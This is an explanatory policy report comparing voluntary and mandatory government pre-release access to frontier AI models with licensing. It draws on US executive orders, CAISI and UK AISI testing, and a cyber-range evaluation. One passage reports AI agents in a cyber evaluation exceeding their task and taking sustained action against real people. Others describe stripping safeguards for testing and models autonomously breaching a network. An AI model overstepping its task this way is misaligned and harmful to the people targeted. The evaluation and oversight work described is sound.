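# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and how it differs from licensing

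## What is the difference between showing officials a model and needing their permission?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In the United States, the best-known ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. At the end of training, a developer has a file of weights, the billions of numbers that encode what the model has learned, and the software to run the model. Anyone else with the weights and enough computing power can also run it.

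Frontier AI models can do some things that are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A government that wants to know about these dangers before a model is released has two broad options. It can ask or require the developer to show it the model, or it can forbid release until an official approves. The two are easy to confuse because officials may test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities in both cases, but only the second makes release depend on their approval.

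### The stages of a release

After training a model, a developer usually deploys it internally, which means using it before releasing it or without ever doing so. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicted that the most advanced future systems would first be used inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used internally before public release. A company may also never release a model and instead use it internally, for instance to help design the next one.

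The developer often then gives selected customers or trusted partners a limited preview before general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in mid-2026, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). For general release, the developer can keep the model's weights (its parameters) private and let the public use the model through the developer's servers, where it can still change the model or switch it off. The developer can instead make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download, but then nobody can recall it.

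The clearest reason for officials to see a model before release is that it may do harm before anyone notices, even if it is hosted and its developer can withdraw it. Early warning gives hospitals, banks and software makers time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit. Hacking is also the danger that testers can measure best. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a model either exploits a given vulnerability or fails to, whereas tests of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon are much more contested.

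A check at release still comes late. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that current rules mostly apply once a system is available to outsiders, so governments see little of what companies do with it before then. A thief could steal the weights in the months before release. Chatham House adds that restrictions imposed just before release do nothing to slow earlier development. These objections apply to both access and approval if they start only at release.

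### Terms, and five questions that separate them

Pre-release access lets officials use and test a model before its release, but the access itself gives them no power over the release. It can be voluntary, as under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). When access is mandatory, the law requires developers to give it to officials but not to wait for their approval. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require access 21 days before release.

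A stop order is a power to block, delay or reverse a release that would otherwise be lawful. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. When the rule applies to a single model, which the developer may not release until an authority clears it, this report calls it model approval, or preclearance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use "approval regulation" for schemes of this kind, in which a company must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it gets permission. In their account, permission could be required before training, before publication of the weights, or before the public can use the model on the developer's servers.

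The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly, to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". A scheme's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it is licensing. It is more useful to ask whether the developer must take part, what happens if officials say nothing, who has to prove what, what officials can do with a bad result, and who can appeal.

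| | Must the developer take part? | If officials say nothing | Burden of proof | After a bad result, officials can | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | No | The model ships | None | Advise and warn | No decision to appeal |
| Mandatory access | Yes | The model ships | None as to safety | Advise and warn | Developer, against a penalty for withholding the model |
| Mandatory access plus a court-issued stop order | Yes | The model ships | Officials must show danger | Ask a court to block release | The side that loses in court |
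| Fixed waiting period with a right to object | Yes | The model ships when the period ends | Officials must justify an objection | Object, or extend the wait | Developer, against the objection |
| Model approval | Yes | The model waits | Developer must show safety | Refuse, or attach conditions | Developer, against a refusal or (with more trouble) a delay |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it often is for a new model. US chemicals regulation is an example. Until 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would drop a new chemical from review if the only problem was a lack of information about it, which favored the manufacturer. EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) explains that under the amended law, insufficient information alone requires the agency to act.

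Appeals are more complicated than the table suggests. A developer that has been refused has a written decision to challenge in court. Suing is harder when the agency hasn't responded, although the Administrative Procedure Act defines "agency action" to include a failure to act, which gives the developer a way to sue. If the developer wins, the court will ordinarily order the agency to make a decision, and the agency may still refuse permission.

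### A dangerous finding on day 20

A hypothetical developer, Alder, gives officials its new model on day 0 and plans to release it publicly on day 30. On day 20, the testers discover that the model can, without human help, break into a type of server that many hospitals use.

Under voluntary access, the testers tell Alder what they found. Alder may postpone the release, train the model to refuse such requests, or alert the maker of the server software and give it time to write a patch. It may also do none of these things and release the model on day 30. Officials can urge it to act, and can warn the hospitals if the confidentiality terms allow, but the access gives them no stronger powers. They have even these options only if Alder volunteered for testing. Just Security's main complaint about the voluntary approach is that it cannot cover a developer that declines to take part, or one that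 cooperates now and later changes its mind.

Mandatory access addresses only that complaint. Even if Alder is reluctant, it has to hand over the model, so the testers make a discovery they would otherwise have missed, and the hospitals may get ten days' warning. But such a law penalizes hiding a model, and Alder hasn't hidden anything, so it can still release the model on day 30 if it is determined to.

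If only a court can issue a stop order, officials have ten days to bring a case and persuade a judge that the danger meets the legal standard, and their evidence may include test results too sensitive to present in open court. The release stops if the judge rules for them before day 30. The model ships if the judge rules against them, or if there is no ruling by day 30 and the law doesn't allow a temporary freeze. Much depends on who has to go to court first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a Senate draft under which the government could block a model and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Alder would probably have to hold its release during that litigation, whereas under a court-issued order officials have to win before the release stops.

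Merger review in the United States already combines a fixed waiting period with a right to object. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then, in most cases, wait 30 days. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency may let the time run out, which allows the deal to close, or demand more information. If it demands more, the companies can't close until they have substantially complied and a further period has passed, usually another 30 days. To block the deal after that, the agency needs a court order. If the same rules governed Alder, and officials sent their demand on day 20 and Alder answered it by day 30, the earliest release date would move to day 60. Officials would gain a month without having to prove anything, but to hold the model beyond day 60 they would have to go before a judge, as in the previous case. They might not always need to, since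 the FTC notes that merging companies sometimes give up once they learn that a challenge is likely.

Under model approval, day 30 was only the date Alder hoped to release the model. The finding goes into the file, and officials either refuse approval or ask for a fix, which Alder must show works. Officials do not need to rush to court to stop a release on day 30, because Alder cannot release the model without their approval.

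### The same model and an office that never finishes

In the same example, a weaker testing office might have a handful of staff and two other models in the queue. If it has not reached the hospital servers by day 30, nobody in government will know about the danger, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

If officials have no evidence against a model, the developer can release it under either voluntary or mandatory access. A power to seek a stop order doesn't change this, because officials have nothing to put before a judge. Under a waiting period, the developer can release the model when the time is up, unless officials can extend the period. Overworked officials will be tempted to do so, because requesting more information takes only one letter. Under an approval requirement, the developer must wait until officials approve the model, even past day 90, and every harmless model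 behind it in the queue is delayed too.

The silent default, the outcome when officials say nothing, therefore distinguishes these systems better than the words "voluntary" and "mandatory", which describe what the developer must do. If officials are still silent on day 30, a developer may release its model under mandatory access but not under model approval, although both are mandatory. A willing developer gets the same result under voluntary access as under mandatory access. Other labels can also mislead. An approval law that treats an application as granted after 30 days of silence in effect creates a waiting period. If officials can extend a waiting period without limit, developers in effect need their approval. Drafters do not always specify the default. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that Warner's bill does not specify what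 happens if testing overruns the 21 days.

When nobody has had time to test a model, releasing it by default could let out a dangerous model, but withholding it by default could hold back a harmless one. Mistakenly releasing a dangerous model is less serious when it runs on the developer's servers, because a later stop order can still reverse the release, which isn't possible with an open-weight model.

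In 2016, the United States went from requiring notice for new chemicals to requiring permission. Under the old law, according to Bloomberg Environment, a company could start manufacturing a chemical if it notified the EPA and the agency took no action within 90 days. Since June 2016, the statute, as published on GovInfo, has required the company to give notice and the EPA to review it and make a formal determination before manufacturing can start. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but it still has to decide, and the company can't start until it does.

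The deadline proved weak. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *New Chemicals Program* (2025) that the EPA typically made its determination within the first 90 days in less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed described delays, which they attributed partly to a lack of staff and expertise. Ten said the review process had affected them financially, and six said it favored older chemicals already on the market. GAO warns that these interviews do not represent the whole industry, and it did not check the companies' accounts of their losses, so the figure on deadlines is the stronger evidence.

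Under the old law, companies could proceed if the EPA did not respond in time, but many chose to wait. On the day the law changed, the EPA had 334 notices under review, and in 199 of them the company itself had asked to stop the clock. In 115 of those cases the agency had already made a tentative finding of possible risk, and the companies were negotiating restrictions or running tests; the other 84 were awaiting a deeper review. These figures overstate the share of slow cases, since the quick ones were no longer under review. The companies that waited presumably expected something worse if they pressed ahead. AI developers could likewise end up waiting in practice for approval that no law requires, a situation called de facto licensing.

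### Permission for a company, a model or an export

A government can license the developer instead of each model, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023. Under their framework, as quoted in *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), the license would depend on the company's programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and regulators could audit applicants. This is closer to licensing a doctor than to approving a treatment. A company in good standing could release new models without a separate decision on each, unless its license said otherwise.

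Under a developer license, officials in the day-20 example cannot withhold approval of Alder's model, because the model doesn't need approval. They can threaten to revoke the license, but only if Alder has broken its conditions. Revoking it would also affect everything else the company does, so regulators may hesitate to go that far over one finding. The advantage of a developer license is that it can cover the months before anyone proposes a release. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. They argued that a deployment license alone might be inadequate, because someone could steal or leak the model before deployment, or the developer might never intend to deploy it widely.

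An export license concerns where a model goes and who receives it. An official can refuse one without finding that the model is unsafe for the public at home. In principle, Alder could sell to every American hospital without permission but need it for a single customer abroad. This distinction is hard to maintain for an internet service, because a developer that cannot reliably tell its foreign users from its domestic ones may have to shut out both. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, on June 12, 2026, and the public lost access to them. No American law required approval of either model before release, but for users the controls had the same effect as a stop order.

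## What do officials do with early access?

Well before the export controls of June 2026, British and American officials were testing unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements with the developers.

### How the arrangements arose

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding. Britain also set up a testing body that year, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release.

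President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, instead legally required the developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their own safety tests. A duty to report is weaker than a duty to give access, because officials who only read a company's results depend on the company's choice of tests. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

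In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The department later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The Congressional Research Service points out that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include other frontier developers.

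Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Testing itself probably changed less. By the day of the announcement, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

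### What the developer hands over

At a minimum, developers can let testers use the model through an interface, sending requests to the developer's servers and reading the replies as a paying customer would. Testers then see the model much as the public will, with its safeguards working. But users can find wordings that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing. To learn what the model could do in those cases, testers need a version with the safeguards off. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

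Developers can remove more than one layer of safeguards for testers. A developer trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, and usually also runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies and block dangerous ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how a tester can test each layer separately. SecureBio, a private organization that studies biological risks, received one version of OpenAI's model without the biological classifiers, another without either layer, and others with the full safeguards that customers would get. If the full version refuses a request and the version without classifiers answers it, only the classifiers are blocking it.

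The most extensive access a developer could give is the model's weights. Officials could then run the model on their own machines, retrain it and study its internal workings without the developer seeing their questions. That matters when the questions are secret, as they would be in a test of knowledge about nuclear weapons. But officials would have to guard a file that foreign intelligence services would want. The Congressional Research Service raises a milder form of this worry about the 2026 executive order, that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems may attract attackers.

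NIST's announcement provides for testing in classified environments but does not mention model weights. A classified network cannot simply connect to a commercial service on the public internet, so some developers presumably install a copy of the model on that network or run a sealed-off service for the government.

### What the testers run, and who learns the result

Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are the easiest tests to repeat across models. One of them, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a working attack from a software vulnerability it is given. CAISI and the British institute used it in a joint study of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A cyber range is more demanding because the model has to plan an attack on a whole simulated network, chain many steps together and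 recover when one fails. The British evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 combined benchmarks and ranges with an assessment of the safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Some tests check whether the model behaves badly without a malicious user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes UK AISI evaluations of alignment (whether the model acts as its developer and users intend) and monitorability (how easily an overseer can detect misbehavior, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning). The institute had results by the time OpenAI published the card on September 3, 2026, which suggests that it had the model before the public did.

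Testing a dangerous model can itself do harm. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring of tests and reassessed how it designs them, and it could resume most of its work.

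The developer learns what the testers found, and many officials may too. Evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. The public learns only what the testers or the developer decide to publish. The developer decides what to do about the findings, as NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements".

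### The Zero Energy test

The most detailed recent example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in this one, because the aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to see whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path by itself.

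Two models passed the institute's cyber test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, though the institute says more time or different prompting might have helped. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for the newer model, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refers to the single best run, which cost $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments on it and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

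The test conditions favored the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions. The network had automated defenses, but nobody was watching it and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but in effect began like an intruder who already has a foothold.

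The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, which is still very high. The larger uncertainty is that all 12 runs took place on one network with one setup error, and more runs on the same network would not reduce it. In the next version, the institute plans to test the two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

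UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from November 10 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI released it on November 17. The runs with the other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, probably came after their release. The institute began building its harder ranges after April and took five months to build this one, so the first runs took place in September or later. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and published the system card for GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

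OpenAI told *The Guardian* that, after the British test, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. The test didn't necessarily prompt these changes, since four days is a short time to design new safeguards and OpenAI was also running its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, rates the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level on the company's own risk scale. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target. The British result supports the rating, and its main use to OpenAI may have been as an outside check on a judgment the company had reached, or was about to reach, by itself.

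### A gap that testers found before release

SecureBio's assessment of the same model is a clearer case of testing that changed a safeguard. SecureBio is not a government body, but it had access similar to CAISI's, and the published dates let readers trace how the testing led to the change.

OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, three weeks before the launch. One of SecureBio's benchmarks consists of requests for help evading biological screening, such as the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on orders. Without classifiers, earlier OpenAI models had tended to refuse these requests, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. Nearly all the protection on this task therefore came from the classifiers rather than the model's own training. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. After it reported the behavior,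 OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the task.

Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so a customer using the model normally would probably not have got an answer even without the fix. The fix restored a second layer of protection, which would matter if someone got past the classifiers. SecureBio also found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities.

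SecureBio reported its first results 18 days before release, so OpenAI had time to retrain or adjust the model and send it back for retesting. UK AISI finished four days before release. A serious problem found then would have left OpenAI little choice but to postpone the launch or go ahead and rely on its other safeguards.

### Who gets to test first

If early access lasts only a few days, it matters which government gets it. In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *Politico* reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

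The administration said it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown flaws in government software, each additional organization that holds it is another place it could leak from. But the British institute exists to find such flaws, has close links to Britain's cyber defense agency, and had published joint work with CAISI only two months earlier. Delaying its tests could also delay warnings that would help American companies, which use much of the same software.

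An official told *Politico* that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was more likely a rule that Britain had to wait until the Americans had finished testing than an outright ban on sharing, since OpenAI's system card of September 3 includes British evaluations. But such a rule can have the same effect as a ban. If American testing takes up all the time before launch (the June 2026 executive order allows for up to 30 days), British testers get the model when everyone else does.

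Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a set of American organizations. It said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute. The effect on OpenAI is less clear, because the reports do not name a model that it withheld.

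On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed this request, so developers could again give Britain early access without going against its wishes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the story from Reuters, included no confirmation from the administration or either company. A month later, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which confirmed the reversal for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

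The episode showed that voluntary access can fail even when developers are willing to give it. Britain had no legal right to see these models, and both companies shut it out at their own government's request without breaking any agreement or law.

### What stays private

Early access has given governments an earlier and more independent view of frontier models than they had in 2023. Before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, UK AISI knew from its own tests that the model could break into a defended network. Defenders outside government got no public head start. UK AISI published its results two weeks after the launch, and the National Cyber Security Centre then urged organizations to reassess their defenses, though officials may have warned some of them privately.

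It is much harder to tell how often official testing changes a model. NIST does not say how many of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations found a serious problem, or how many led a developer to change something. Publicly known cases are also a poor sample, since developers have more reason to publicize a flaw they fixed than one they chose not to fix.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers, and a company will not give access to an unreleased model to an office that might reveal its trade secrets. These reasons do not obviously apply to summary figures, such as the number of models tested, the days allowed for each and the number of times a developer made a change.

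In the United States, the rules of the voluntary scheme have also been kept secret. The White House finalized its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and told a handful of companies that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry feared companies that had not been briefed would stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it. The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

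## What did the June 2026 executive order set up, and why did it rule out licensing?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic did not release the model publicly but gave it to a limited group of organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. OpenAI soon offered selected companies and agencies a preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had similar abilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes federal agencies scrambling for access to Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. The two companies were deciding who could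 prepare for these models and when, and the government had no settled procedure for handling them.

### From "just like an FDA drug" to a canceled signing

On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order for future models that create vulnerabilities. Developers would release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. Taken literally, Hassett was describing a system in which developers would have to prove their models safe to get approval for release. MeriTalk reported that Hassett expected Mythos to go through the process first.

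Other officials quickly backed away from the idea. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played the remark down inside the administration. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a council of outside science advisers, answered Hassett on the same network. He argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within six months whatever American companies did, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of restraining American developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought voluntary testing at CAISI was enough and warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. But some of Trump's own supporters, including Steve Bannon and more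 than 60 allied figures, urged him to make testing mandatory.

The draft order let developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release, and it already contained a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

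Sacks had phoned the president that morning. According to reports cited in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), he passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing. Görgen, citing *The Washington Post*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk also spoke with Trump in the hours before the cancellation. These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, so it is hard to say whose call mattered most.

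Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, twelve days later. CSIS found it largely the same as the leaked draft, except that the access period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Sacks and the companies therefore gained a shorter access period by stopping the ceremony, but the clause ruling out licensing was already in the draft they stopped.

That was still a substantial gain. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and each had stayed with the government for the full 90 days, officials would have held about six models at any time. At 30 days, they would have held about two. A shorter period also fits more easily into the weeks developers already spend on final tests.

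### Clause (a): a secret threshold for hacking ability

Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, gave federal agencies 60 days to build a test and a framework for using it. Three agencies lead the work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The Commerce Department only consults, through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, even though CAISI had done most of the government's testing until then. Görgen describes a turf war between the intelligence agencies and Commerce over who would evaluate models.

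Clause (a) requires a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) and most other commentary treat the NSA as the body that designates models.

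The threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

Clause (a) also differs from earlier federal policy because it relies on a classified test of a model's abilities. Biden's order used the amount of computation that went into training, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy accepts that computation is a crude guide to danger, partly because later adjustments to a model can add abilities with little extra computing. But a developer cannot plan around a classified test, because it may not learn that its model is covered until it has spent heavily on training. De Mooy proposes keeping the tests secret but publishing a simple screen, much as export rules for encryption long listed the key lengths that brought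 a product under control.

### Clause (b): access before the partners, not before the public

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

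The clause sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that gives officials its model for five days has still done what the clause describes. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which can be well before the public does, though news coverage often describes it as 30 days before public release. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, gives officials a covered model on day 0 and uses the whole period. Its partners get the model on day 30, and the public gets it after the partner preview, whose length the order does not limit. If the preview lasted two weeks, roughly as long as the limited release of GPT-5.6, the public would get the model around day 44.

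The word "other" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets access first. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, interprets the clause as giving the government exclusive access before a developer provides the model to anyone else. On that reading, the UK AI Security Institute would have to wait until after the US government had access, which is what the White House asked for in September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists sharing with foreign governments among the matters that the administration has not clarified.

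The order includes partners for defensive reasons, since early access to a model that finds software flaws is much more useful if someone is ready to fix them. The order also calls for making covered models available, where appropriate, to agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It sets up a clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

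But early access is also commercially valuable, and the order does not define "trusted partner" or give any criteria for choosing one. The fact sheet issued with the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Frazier and Rozenshtein support the voluntary process but concede that helping to choose the partners gives officials a way to pick winners and losers. By August about 100 organizations had access, according to De Mooy, with no published rules on eligibility. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a deliberately extreme example, in which one political party's national committee becomes a trusted partner before an election and the other's does not. Nobody has alleged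 that this happened, but nothing in the order prevents it.

### Clause (c): what the disclaimer rules out

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing, or distributing new AI models.

The order's licensing clause is narrower than Sacks suggested when he said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The clause is a rule for interpreting section 3, so no agency can cite that section as its authority for a licensing scheme. Agencies can still use licensing powers they have under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves each department's legal authority. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power over exports, which it used against two Anthropic models ten days later. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court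 against the government, so a developer that thought it faced a disguised licensing requirement would need to sue under some other law.

Trump probably gave up nothing by including the disclaimer. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The order names no such statute and relies only on the president's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

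Politics explains better than the lack of a statute why the White House moved so fast from Hassett's comparison to a voluntary plan, since there was no statute on May 6 either. The order's opening lines credit American leadership in AI to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and the fact sheet contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The White House science office gave another reason when it objected to press coverage it thought exaggerated the order's reach. It wrote that oversight of all new models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

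### What the order leaves out

The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, or for one that takes part and ignores what officials find. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials find a danger. They can only advise and warn, as with any voluntary access, though they may have some influence over which partners get the model, because they and the developer choose those partners together.

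De Mooy points out that the order also does not specify when the 30 days begin, whether officials can ask for more, how a developer can contest a finding that its model is covered, or what the public will learn afterward. Gizmodo, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources, wrote that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The pause was either short or partial, since CAISI published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute that summer.

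The order is stricter with people who misuse AI than with the companies that develop it. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Görgen, writing about the same provision in the draft, objected that users faced criminal liability while the companies that built the models faced only a request. This overstates the contrast a little, because hacking was already a crime and the provision creates no new offense. But developers can refuse everything the order requests of them.

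### Would a voluntary review stay voluntary?

Sacks, who had helped to stop the May draft, defended the June order on the day Trump signed it. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes his post at length. Sacks acknowledged the fear that the order "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'" but gave three reasons not to worry. First, he cited the disclaimer. Second, he called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Third, he said officials had agreed in discussions to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to small updates, such as the move from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

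His third reason is the weakest, because the order does not contain the limit he described. It provides for a threshold of ability, not a test for sudden jumps. Once one model passes a fixed threshold, every later version that is at least as good at hacking will pass it too, however small the update. As the industry improves, more ordinary releases would be covered. Officials could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly or exempting updates, but the public cannot check whether they have, since the threshold is classified.

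His second reason holds only if the partner preview is short or would have happened anyway. For a developer that had planned to go straight to general release, the preview adds time beyond the government's 30 days.

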